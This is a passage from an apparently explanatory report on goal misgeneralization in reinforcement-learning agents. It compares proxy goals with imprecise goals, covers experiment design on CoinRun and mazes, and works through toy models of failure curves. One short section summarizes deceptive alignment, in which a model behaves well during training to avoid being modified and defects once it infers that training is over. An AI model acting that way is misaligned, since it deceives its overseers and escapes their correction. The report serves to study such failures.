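# Sudden versus gradual goal failure as distribution shift grows

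## Two ways a learned goal can be wrong

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system meets conditions that differ from those of its training and keeps its skills, but uses them to pursue something its designers did not want. The learned goal can be wrong in at least two ways. It may be a different goal that happened to call for the same behavior as the intended one during training, or it may be an imprecise version of the intended goal. A natural conjecture is that the first kind of goal fails abruptly as conditions move away from those of training, while the second fails gradually. Much of the evidence comes from simple video games.

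### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well a program plays levels it has never encountered. The character starts at the far left of the level, with obstacles between it and a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

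The program controlling the character is the agent. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Reward* is the number the game gives the agent after an action, and in CoinRun only reaching the coin earns any. *Return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin the agent reaches after 500 steps counts about 61% as much as one it reaches immediately. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase expected return.

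CoinRun's levels are *procedurally generated*, meaning a program builds each one from a number, and a new number gives a new layout. One set of agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, and each agent saw roughly two million different ones. The *training distribution* is the set of levels that can come up in training and the probability of each. A *distribution shift* is a change to a different distribution at test time.

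In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on two million different level layouts, but always put the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents with the coin in random accessible places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

The *intended goal* is what the designers reward and want the agent to pursue, here reaching the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that required nearly the same behavior in training, here reaching the end of the level. A *distinguishing level* is one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less reward under the intended goal than pursuing the intended goal would. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal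 for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is "possibly" distinguishing, by a margin C, if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best return available under the intended goal. The word "possibly" matters in practice because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it on the way to the end of the level.

The same paper describes a shift with two numbers. The *training share*, α, is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing, and the *test share*, β, is the same fraction among test levels. In the basic CoinRun experiment, α is zero. The paper treats α near 0 with β near 1 as the worrying case, because training gives almost no reason to prefer the intended goal, yet almost every test level requires it.

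### Wrong goal or lost skill

In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded if and only if it took the coin, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore uses the game to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers want.

Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from *capability failure*, in which the system stops doing anything effective under the new conditions, whatever its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order in a 3D world by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order,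 the agent followed that partner just as skillfully and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. Getting stuck would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent earned less by competently following the wrong partner.

Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization when test reward is low and the agent's path is better explained by some goal than by a fixed routine with no goal. In a test on a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for a policy that went to the old goal position, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and then moved at random when its starting point changed. This calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in CoinRun they classify failures by outcome instead. Dying or getting stuck is a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues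 also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that with a little tuning it would learn to achieve that goal much faster than it would from scratch.

The distinction matters when reading a plot of failures, because lost skill can also reduce performance, suddenly or slowly, and that isn't evidence of a wrong goal. It also matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. Improving that model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the agent's estimate of reward is skewed, better planning could make it pursue the wrong outcome more efficiently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says the two failures are often hard to separate outside toy settings, partly because a wrong goal may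 itself lead to incapable behavior.

### Proxy alignment and approximate alignment

The split between substitute goals and blurred goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper discusses *mesa-optimizers*, learned models that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an internal objective, called the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select the model. A mesa-optimizer is *pseudo-aligned* when the two objectives agree on past training data but not robustly across the data it may meet later. In the paper's example, an agent trains in mazes where all the doors are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, but can lead the agent to different objects in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are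 not doors.

In *proxy alignment*, one of several forms of pseudo-alignment, the model has learned to optimize a proxy for the base objective instead of the base objective. A cleaning robot might optimize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another might optimize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner and start vacuuming up the soil in a potted plant. In both cases, the proxy and the base objective are causally linked in training, so something that raises the proxy also raises the base objective.

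In *approximate alignment*, the mesa-objective and the base objective are approximately the same function. They differ by some error because the model has to represent the objective internally, and programmers cannot write it in directly. Hubinger and colleagues give only an abstract example, a network that cannot represent its objective perfectly. In CoinRun, an example might be an agent that values the spots beside the coin almost as much as the coin, so it sometimes stops short. This report uses the plainer name *imprecise goal* for the intended goal represented with some error.

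Applying these terms to game-playing agents stretches them slightly. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it. "Goal" in such experiments has the behavioral sense that Shah and colleagues give it. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally.

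### The conjecture

A model that has learned a proxy goal behaves well until the proxy stops correlating with the intended goal as it did in training, and then fails almost immediately. If the model has instead learned an imprecise version of the intended goal, its behavior gets steadily worse as the shift grows.

This conjecture is a later inference from the definitions, and Hubinger and colleagues do not make it. Their closest remark concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training because it has inferred that bad behavior would get it modified. They write that for the systems of 2019, a slight mismatch between training and later use "need not be problematic", as long as whatever bears on the task stays much the same. A sufficiently advanced deceptive model might be an exception, because it could take a very subtle shift as a sign that the threat of modification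 has passed. They class deceptive alignment as a form of proxy alignment, so this is a proxy that might fail abruptly. But the model's inference that training is over would trigger the failure, and they do not extend the point to ordinary proxies or contrast it with approximate alignment. Langosco and colleagues also write that agents pursuing imperfect proxies "may fail suddenly", but they mean as the agents become more capable, not as the shift grows.

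The inference is easy to make because the coin is either at the end of the level or it isn't, whereas an error in locating the coin can be any size. Predicting the shape of a curve from that intuition takes further assumptions, above all about what the experimenter varies. The experimenter might vary the share of distinguishing levels or the *displacement*, d, which is the distance between the intended target's usual training position and its position in one test level. A *divergence curve* plots how often, or how badly, behavior departs from the intended goal against the size of the shift. A *threshold* is a narrow range of the varied quantity within which most of the change in behavior happens. Experimenters need to repeat all of this over several *seeds*, the random starting points of training runs, because two runs that differ only in seed can produce different learned goals.

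If the conjecture held, a tester could identify the kind of error by plotting behavior across a set of test levels, without finding the goal inside the network. This would help because the two errors call for different repairs. Hubinger and colleagues trace one source of pseudo-alignment to training environments that do not contain enough information to tell the candidate objectives apart, and the direct repair is to add levels that distinguish them. They connect approximation error with a model's capacity. A model that cannot represent the objective faithfully can be approximately aligned at best, and a larger model is less likely to have this problem. A tester could also use the shape of the plot to judge how much evidence a passed test provides. Good behavior at a moderate shift is some evidence about a slightly larger shift if degradation is smooth, but very little if the moderate shift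 is just below a threshold for sudden failure.

### Where a proxy ends and an approximation begins

All this assumes that the two kinds of error are distinct. Suppose each goal is a function that scores every episode. On CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" give a competent run the same score, and they still agree almost everywhere on a test set where the coin moves in one level out of a thousand. By that measure, the proxy is an excellent approximation of the intended goal. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues excludes it only through the clause about where the error comes from, which a tester cannot observe.

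Real agents can also be hard to place in one category or the other. In one of the games that Shah and colleagues built, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields against them. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps, in which trained agents often destroy the monsters before the end. A "spectrum of goals" fit the training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present. The agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on the long episodes, but it didn't go as far as always preferring shields. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent may have learned a rival target, "yellow thing", or it may have learned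 "yellow line" with the shape left out.

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a more radical complaint. It argues that a mesa-objective and a base objective are never the same type of function and that by default there is no general way to compare them. If so, "approximately the same" has no clear meaning until someone supplies a common scale. Hubinger had milder reservations about the classification. In an earlier post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, he writes that he still relies on it heavily, but adds two types that it does not fully cover.

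A cruder distinction is enough for experiments. A proxy goal has its own target, which an experimenter can name and move separately from the intended one. An imprecise goal is aimed at the intended target, but with some error. The end of the level counts as a proxy because an experimenter can leave it in place and move the coin. The shields and the yellow gem are proxies for the same reason. The agent that stops just short of the coin has an imprecise goal, because its stopping place moves with the coin.

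The objection about degree still applies to part of this distinction. Whether a second target exists is a yes-or-no question, but how strongly the agent is drawn to it can take any value, as with the shields. The distinction also depends on the experimenter thinking of the right proxy, because pursuit of a proxy that nobody has named will look like plain error. Even in CoinRun, identifying the proxy took some work. "The end of the level" could mean the wall or just the rightward direction, and Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with a wall the agent could run through before they could say that the policy was heading right rather than heading for the wall.

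## Choosing what to vary

After naming a proxy, experimenters still have to decide what "a larger shift" means. Published experiments use at least four quantities: the training share and the width of the region where the target appears, which are properties of the training levels, and the test share and the displacement, which are properties of the test levels. A curve plotted against one quantity can't replace a curve plotted against another.

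The differences are easy to see in a maze game where a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In the basic version of training, the cheese is always in the same corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Langosco and colleagues built one version of this game, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built a simpler one on a 13-by-13 grid.

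### Training share

The experimenter varies the training share α by mixing two level generators. One always puts the cheese in the corner, and the other, used with probability α, puts it on a random open square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained separate agents at values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus agents at 0 and 1, and tested them all on random-placement levels. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin's position was random.

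An agent trained at α = 0.01 and an agent trained at α = 0.1 are different networks given the same test. A line joining their scores therefore shows how common distinguishing levels must be before training tends to produce agents that go for the cheese, but not how any one of those agents would behave as conditions moved further from its training.

A sharp rise in such a curve is poor evidence for the conjecture. An agent that always heads for the corner loses training reward only in distinguishing levels. At α = 0.01, it loses at most 0.01 by ignoring the cheese, on a scale where the best possible return is 1. At some larger share of these levels, the loss is big enough for training to correct, and test scores rise. That rise could be steep even if each agent on the curve got worse gradually as the cheese moved away from the corner. A gentle rise is just as ambiguous, because the average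 over seeds can rise slowly even if each run fully learns one goal or the other.

The number of distinguishing levels depends on both the training share, α, and the length of training. In the maze experiments, 256 copies of the game ran in parallel and got new levels every 32,768 steps, for a total of about 1.6 million levels over 200 million steps. About 16 of those levels are distinguishing when α = 0.00001, and about 160,000 when α = 0.1. Training for twice as long would double both counts without changing α.

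The nominal α is also slightly too high. About 7% of the random-placement levels are unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and in about 1 in 169 the cheese lands in the corner anyway, so a nominal α of 10% is effectively about 9.2%.

Curves of this type take a lot of compute because every point needs several training runs. Langosco and colleagues estimate that one run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so seven values of α with eight seeds each would take about 1,700 hours. A run in the simpler maze takes around 40 minutes on a newer processor, so the same design would take about 37 hours.

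### Test share

Varying the test share β requires only one trained agent. The experimenter stops its training and tests it on mixtures of levels with different values of β. However, β is a poor horizontal axis for a divergence curve, because the curve is a straight line whatever the agent has learned.

Let V_same be the agent's average return on levels where the two goals call for the same behavior, and V_apart its average return on distinguishing levels. A test level is distinguishing with probability β, so the average return over the whole mixture is

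V(β) = (1 − β)·V_same + β·V_apart = V_same − β·(V_same − V_apart).

V_same and V_apart don't depend on β, because the policy is fixed and the experimenter changes only how many levels of each type go into the mixture. The mixture's average therefore changes linearly from V_same to V_apart. The same is true of a failure rate or any other average over episodes, regardless of the agent's goal.

Suppose V_same is 0.95 and V_apart is 0.15. The average return is 0.475 + 0.075 = 0.55 at β = 0.5, and it falls by 0.08 for each further ten percentage points of β. One agent with these averages might run to the corner, ignoring the cheese but bumping into it by accident in some distinguishing levels. Another might head for the cheese in every level but usually stop just short when it is somewhere unfamiliar. Their curves would be identical, although the first agent has a proxy goal and the second an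 imprecise one.

Two measurements are enough to draw the line, one with no distinguishing levels and one with only distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report both averages for their agents and omit the mixtures in between, which can be calculated from the two averages. They also split the return this way to prove that if a proxy-optimal agent falls more than C short of the best return in each distinguishing level, it falls more than β·C short over the mixture, so the guaranteed loss is also proportional to β.

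Intermediate values of β are still useful for catching mistakes. With 256 test levels, returns of 0 or 1 and a true average of 0.55, the standard error is about 0.03. An average return of 0.40 at β = 0.5 would be almost five standard errors below the line. Something other than β would probably have changed, such as the layout of the levels or the agent itself.

In some experiments the agent does change. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The game never resets and the agent never stops learning. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cleared every tree in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own chopping determined how often it met a shortage of trees, so no experimenter set β. V_apart also changed,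 because the agent was learning during the shortage. A plot of performance against tree scarcity could bend in such a game, but part of the bend would come from learning.

### Displacement

The conjecture is about how the behavior of one system with a settled goal changes as conditions move away from those of training. Of the four quantities, only displacement fits this description. The experimenter keeps the agent and the level fixed, moves only the intended target, and records what the agent does at each distance d. The corner stays where it was, so d is also the distance between the two possible targets.

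Abdel Sadek and colleagues came close to this design. For each training set-up, they tested the agent from the first of eight seeds on 122 levels. The levels had the same walls and starting square for the mouse, but the cheese was on a different open square in each. The agent played 512 steps per level, and the researchers colored a map of the maze by average return.

Grouping the squares of such a map by their distance from the corner gives a divergence curve, but few squares lie at short distances. On an open grid, two squares are one step from the corner, three are two steps away, and thirteen are twelve steps away. If an agent failed abruptly as soon as the cheese left the corner, the evidence would come from only a few squares in one maze. An experiment designed around d would therefore need many wall layouts.

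Moving the target also changes other things, including the best return any agent could get. In this maze, that maximum is γ^(L−1), where L is the number of steps in the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese. With γ at 0.999, moving the cheese from 25 steps away to 5 raises the maximum from 0.976 to 0.996, which hardly matters. With γ at 0.95, the maximum would rise from 0.29 to 0.81, and a perfect agent would seem to improve just because the cheese was nearer. Dividing the return by the maximum removes most of this effect, as does recording whether the agent reached the cheese.

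The mouse's route also affects whether it gets the cheese. An agent heading for the corner will collect cheese that lies on its path and miss cheese that is just as far from the corner but down a side passage. An experimenter who tests only one position at each distance could mistake this effect of position for an effect of d. Walls also make "distance" ambiguous, since two squares can be close on the grid but many steps apart through the maze. Either measure can be reasonable, but a curve that mixes them would be hard to interpret.

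Displacement can also be non-spatial. In another of the games, the agent collects keys and spends them to open chests. Only opening chests earns reward, and the proxy goal is collecting keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly compare levels with 3 keys and 10 chests to levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Adding keys and removing chests one at a time would create intermediate levels, and the number of surplus keys would serve as d.

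### Width of the training region

An experimenter can also let the target appear anywhere in a region around its usual position during training, and vary the size of that region. Langosco and colleagues did this in their maze, training agents with corner regions of size 1 to 16 and testing them on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. As with α, each point on the curve is a newly trained system. But widening the region changes both how often the cheese is away from the corner and how far away it is.

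If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of an open r × r corner region, it is off the corner in a fraction 1 − 1/r² of levels. On average it is (r − 1)/2 rows and (r − 1)/2 columns from the corner, or r − 1 steps.

The reward for pursuing the proxy also changes. A mouse that starts outside the region and takes a shortest path to the corner crosses between r and 2r − 1 of the region's squares, counting the corner. It therefore picks up the cheese without looking for it in between 1/r and (2r − 1)/r² of levels.

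| Region size r | Cheese off the corner | Mean distance from the corner | Levels where a corner-seeking mouse gets the cheese anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 steps | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 1 step | 50–75% |
| 5 | 96% | 4 steps | 20–36% |
| 10 | 99% | 9 steps | 10–19% |

The share of levels with the cheese off the corner is almost at its maximum by r = 5, but the cheese's distance from the corner keeps growing as r increases. If agents trained at r = 10 do better than agents trained at r = 5, the frequency of displaced cheese can explain very little of the difference. The greater distance and the falling reward for running to the corner can both explain it. At r = 2, the cheese is usually off the corner, but it is so close that a mouse that runs to the corner still collects it at least half the time.

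Walls change all these figures. If a region has m open squares including the corner, the cheese is away from the corner in 1 − 1/m of levels, so a single wall in a 2 × 2 region lowers the share from 75% to 67%. Langosco and colleagues generated their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open squares, so cheese one row from the corner may be many steps away from it.

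Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated frequency from distance in a follow-up experiment by setting them independently. A fraction α of training levels came from a generator that put the cheese in a corner region of variable width, and the rest had it in the corner itself. With α at 0.1 and no walls, widening the region from 2 to 13 squares would raise the share of training levels with displaced cheese only from 7.5% to 9.9%, but would raise the mean distance from the corner within the region from 1 step to 12.

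In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues varied the width of the region where coins could appear during training, which always ended at the right-hand side of the level. They placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so training with coins in "the rightmost 20%" used three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%. Two of those are short of the end, so the coin was away from the end in about 67% of training levels, a share that a reader could easily take to be 20%. The coin's mean distance from the end was 10% of the level's length.

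They also tested trained agents on progressively wider ranges of coin positions. Each range includes all the earlier positions, so its score is a running average, which can make an abrupt failure look gradual. For example, an agent might earn 10 when the coin is at the end and 2 when it is anywhere else. Its average reward over one, two, three, four and five positions is 10, 6, 4.7, 4 and 3.6. The curve declines gradually even though the agent's behavior changed completely at the first step. If A_k is the average over k equally likely positions, the reward at the newest position is k·A_k − (k − 1)·A_(k−1). For the third position, that gives 14 − 12 = 2. Plotting the reward at each position separately gives a displacement curve.

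| Quantity varied | What is held fixed | What its curve can reveal | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share α | The test levels and the length of training | How common distinguishing levels must be before training tends to select the intended goal | Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun; Abdel Sadek and colleagues, mazes |
| Test share β | The trained system, and the levels of each type | Two averages joined by a straight line, with no information about the type of goal | Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who report the two averages |
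| Displacement d | The trained system, the walls and the starting position | How one system's behavior changes as the intended target moves away from the proxy's target | Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 122 cheese positions in one maze |
| Width of the training region | The test levels, and α if the experimenter sets it separately | How much variety in position training needs, with frequency and distance mixed together unless α is separate | Langosco and colleagues, maze; Shah and colleagues, CoinRun |

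## Working out what each kind of goal predicts

The conjecture predicts that as distribution shift grows, a proxy goal fails suddenly and an imprecise goal fails gradually. We can check this with simple arithmetic before training an agent. We assume a goal, move the target a distance d from its training position, and calculate how often an agent with that goal would collect it. Models A, B and C below are illustrations invented for this report, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than taken from any experiment.

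All three models use a corridor with one target, which was always at position 0 in training. In a test level, the target is at position d. The agent walks along the corridor, stops once, and collects the target if it stops within distance r. Every calculation sets r to 1, so d is measured in units of the agent's reach.

### Model A: a pull toward the old position

Suppose the target is a distance d from its old position at 0, and the agent heads for the point (1 − w)·d, where w is the strength of the pull from the old position. At w = 1, the agent has a pure proxy goal. It returns to position 0 and ignores the target, like the mouse that runs to the corner. At w = 0.2, its goal is imprecise, and it covers only 80% of the distance. Such partial pulls are plausible because Langosco and colleagues report that their maze agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese's training region was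 quite large.

The agent misses the target by d − (1 − w)·d = w·d, so it succeeds only when d is at most r/w. The pure proxy succeeds up to d = 1 and the slightly biased agent up to d = 5, and each always fails beyond its limit. Both curves drop vertically at these limits, so the imprecise goal fails as suddenly as the proxy, but at a larger d.

Suppose the experimenter instead records how far each agent misses, keeping the same agents and levels. The distance is d for the pure proxy and 0.2·d for the biased agent, so both curves are straight lines. In this model, the shape of the curve depends on how failure is measured, and the strength of the pull changes only its scale.

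Real agents don't stop in exactly the same place every time. Let the stopping point vary around (1 − w)·d with a normal distribution of standard deviation s. The chance of success is then

P(success) = Φ((r − w·d)/s) − Φ((−r − w·d)/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With s = 1, success is 0.68, 0.48, 0.16 and 0.02 when w·d is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since w and d appear only as a product, every value of w gives the same curve, stretched horizontally by 1/w. The pure proxy falls to 0.16 at d = 2, and the biased agent falls to 0.16 at d = 10.

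Because of this stretching, the spacing of the tests can make the pure proxy seem to fail suddenly and the biased agent gradually, which an experimenter could easily mistake for confirmation of the conjecture. At d = 0, 5 and 10, the pure proxy gives 0.68, 0.00 and 0.00, while the biased agent gives 0.68, 0.48 and 0.16. But the pure proxy would also have given 0.68, 0.48 and 0.16 at d = 0, 1 and 2. Its early failure is still informative, because it indicates a strong pull toward the old position.

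### Model B: error without bias

An agent might instead aim at the right place but locate it less accurately farther from familiar positions. Suppose its stopping point is normally distributed around the target with standard deviation 0.2·d. Its chance of success is then 2Φ(r/(0.2·d)) − 1, which is 0.68 at d = 5, 0.38 at d = 10 and 0.20 at d = 20.

The smooth prediction holds here. The success rate stays close to 1 up to about d = 2, then declines over a long range, and at large distances it is roughly 4/d. At d = 20, this agent still succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, because its errors scatter on both sides of the target and some are small. The biased agent from Model A almost never succeeds at that distance, because its typical miss is four times its reach. Bias is therefore easier to distinguish from scatter at large displacements than at small ones.

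The slope depends on assuming that the error grows in proportion to distance, which doesn't follow from the definition of an imprecise goal. Suppose an agent located the target accurately when it could see it and guessed when it couldn't. The agent's error would jump at the edge of its view, and the success curve would drop there too.

### Model C: two goals in competition

A system could also contain both goals and pursue one or the other. Suppose that in each attempt the agent goes either to the target or to the old position, and chooses the target with probability

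p(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−(4 − 0.8·d))).

The target's advantage over the old position is 4 − 0.8·d, which shrinks as the target moves somewhere less familiar. The probability of choosing the target is 0.98 at d = 0, 0.50 at d = 5 and 0.02 at d = 10. Near d = 0 the choice hardly matters, because the two places are within reach of each other.

This agent has a complete proxy goal. When it goes to the old position, it ignores the target entirely. Its curve is still gradual because how often it follows the proxy changes with d.

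The same curve could come from an agent that never chooses at random. Suppose each level has its own breaking point, below which the agent always goes to the target and above which it never does. If the breaking points follow a logistic distribution with center 5 and scale 1.25, the average over levels is exactly p(d). An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by repeating each level many times. Random choice gives intermediate success rates within a level, while fixed breaking points give rates of 0 or 1.

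The curve is more gradual when the agent's choices are more random. Dividing the advantage by a small number before it enters the formula makes p(d) approach a vertical drop at d = 5. Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that entropy regularization, a training method that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, makes the best policy change gradually when the reward changes, though the policy gives up some reward. A gradual curve may therefore partly reflect the training method, whatever goal the agent has.

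The table gives success rates for Models A and B, and the probability of choosing the target for Model C.

| Displacement d | A: pure proxy (w = 1) | A: slight bias (w = 0.2) | B: growing unbiased error | C: competing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
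| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At d = 5, the slightly biased agent and the agent with competing goals score almost the same, 0.48 and 0.50, but they stop in different places. The biased agent's stops cluster around position 4. The agent with competing goals stops at 5 in half its attempts and at 0 in the other half. The stops of the agent with unbiased error scatter around 5.

An experimenter therefore learns much more by recording where the agent stops than by recording whether it succeeds. The direction of the miss also matters, because the average distance missed in Model B, about 0.16·d, is hard to tell from the biased agent's 0.2·d. If misses toward the old position count as negative and misses beyond the target as positive, the biased agent's average is −0.2·d and the unbiased agent's is zero.

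### When small errors do little harm

The slope in the conjecture rests on a premise, that a slightly wrong goal does slightly worse. In one case this is provable. Let U(x) be the true utility of an option x, meaning its value to the designers, and let V(x) be the utility the agent has learned. Suppose the two differ by at most δ for every available option. The agent picks the option a with the highest V, while the best option by U is b. Then:

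- U(a) ≥ V(a) − δ, because V and U differ by at most δ at a.
- V(a) ≥ V(b), because a has the highest learned utility.
- V(b) ≥ U(b) − δ, because V and U differ by at most δ at b.

Together these give U(a) ≥ U(b) − 2δ, which means the agent loses at most 2δ compared with the best choice. The proof does not depend on how the error arose, so it applies equally to a proxy goal and an imprecise one.

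This is consistent with Model A, where a slight bias turned success into complete failure, because a small error in position can be a large error in utility. If being within reach of the target is worth 1 and being anywhere else is worth 0, an agent that prefers a spot just out of reach loses the full 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. If the designers instead cared about getting close, with utility equal to minus the distance from the target, the same bias would give δ = w·d. The agent would then lose w·d, well within the bound of 2·w·d.

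Small errors can also add up over an episode. If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε per step, the error in return can reach about 632·ε with γ = 0.999 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the figures from the original CoinRun. If the coin is worth 1, an error of only 0.001 per step can make δ as large as 0.63. The bound then permits a loss of 1.26, which is more than the coin is worth, so it doesn't rule out missing the coin entirely. For games without a fixed end, Xu gives a similar limit of ε/(1 − γ) on how much a change of ε in the reward can change the value of the best behavior. This limit is 1,000·ε when γ is 0.999.

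The bound holds separately at each displacement, so δ can be a function of d. If δ(d) rises slowly, the largest possible loss rises slowly too. But training limits δ only in the situations that come up in training. Hubinger and colleagues note that the difference between the learned and base objectives could be arbitrarily large outside those situations. For competent runs in CoinRun, δ can jump from zero to the coin's full value as soon as the coin leaves the end of the level, which is the kind of jump the conjecture associates with proxies.

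But a proxy doesn't have to produce a jump. If utility is minus the distance from the target, the pure proxy in Model A has δ(d) = d, which rises steadily from zero. How quickly the two utilities separate depends on what the designers value and what the shift changes, and we can't work out either from whether a goal is labeled a proxy or an approximation.

### Small errors and sudden choices

The 2δ bound limits the harm from a wrong choice, but not how suddenly the choice can change. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of an agent on a line whose reward at position x is c·x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Changing c from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore reverses the best behavior but barely changes the reward at nearby positions.

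The same paper gives an example in which the environment changes instead of the reward. The agent is on a treadmill, and its best policy depends on whether it can outrun the belt. If the agent is much faster than the belt, a small increase in the belt's speed doesn't change the best policy. If it is barely faster, the same increase changes the best policy abruptly. So an agent's actions could change suddenly even if it has exactly the intended goal.

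Xu explains that the choice of action can jump like this when two actions are tied, even though the value of the best behavior changes continuously with the reward. To prove this, Xu adds a bonus to one of the tied actions, which makes it the unique best choice however small the bonus is. If the policy had been spreading its choices evenly over m tied actions, it now puts all its probability on one of them. This moves (m − 1)/m of its probability, which is half with two actions and 90% with ten. If the best action stays unique, the policy changes continuously.

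Xu compares the best policies for slightly different rewards, which in practice would usually mean separately trained systems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also compare separately trained systems in their theorem about a threshold in the training share. But the reasoning about ties also applies to a single system whose target moves. As d grows, the agent's estimates of two actions can cross, and its behavior switches at that point.

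Whether the switch loses much true value depends on the available options. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that care about everything their designers care about but weigh it differently. One example is a restaurant agent that trades customer satisfaction against the number of meals served. For illustration, suppose the true value is 2a + b, where a is satisfaction and b is the number of meals. The learned value is (2 − t)·a + (1 + t)·b, where the error t grows with the shift d as t = d/10.

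Suppose first that the budget buys either good at a constant rate, so a + b = 1. The agent spends everything on satisfaction while 2 − t is greater than 1 + t, which holds until d = 5. It then switches entirely to meals, and the true value falls from 2 to 1. At the switch, δ is 0.5, so the loss of 1 equals the maximum of 2δ, and the bound can't be improved in general.

Suppose that specializing brings diminishing returns, so a² + b² = 1. As d grows, the agent shifts its spending gradually, and the true value falls from 2.24 at d = 0 to 2.12 at d = 5 and 1.79 at d = 10. The errors in the weights are the same as before, and nobody would call either goal a proxy for something else. The true value falls gradually at this restaurant and suddenly at the other because the two offer different trade-offs.

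Cross and colleagues prove that some set of wrong weights can make such an agent reduce the true value to a given level or lower if and only if an efficient outcome that bad exists. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can be increased without decreasing another. In their restaurant example, serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction is efficient, so an agent that cares about both meals and satisfaction could still choose it if its weights were bad enough.

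### Errors in places that tests rarely reach

A learned utility can be accurate almost everywhere and still be useless as a guide to the best option. Cross and colleagues consider a training process that guarantees the learned utility is within some tolerance of the true utility in all but a small fraction of situations. They prove that, however small the tolerance and the fraction, some learned utility meets this guarantee but leads to the worst possible outcome when optimized strongly enough. The main step in the proof is to add a thin spike to the true utility at its lowest point. Random checks will usually miss a spike this narrow, but an agent searching for the highest value will choose that point.

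In their railroad example, an agent sets two switches, and the four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0 to the designers. The last setting causes a crash. The agent has learned the first three values correctly but values the crash at 1.0. Since δ is 1.0 at the crash, the 2δ bound allows any loss. With more switches, the bad setting becomes hard to find by testing. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and a test of 100 different ones chosen at random would miss a single bad setting about 90% of the time.

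The harm can still grow gradually. Cross and colleagues describe an optimizer that chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(k·V), starting from equal chances, where k is its optimizing power. In the railroad example, the average true value is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.01 at k = 50. This error is as large and isolated as an error can be, yet the average value declines smoothly as k grows because the choice probabilities change smoothly with k.

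The theorem shows that such learned utilities exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call the one in their proof "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural learned utilities to be well aligned when the guarantee is strong. The spike is therefore weak evidence about what trained agents will do. The CoinRun proxy is a more realistic problem because it differs from the intended goal across the whole group of levels left out of training, not at one hidden point.

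### Goals that leave something out

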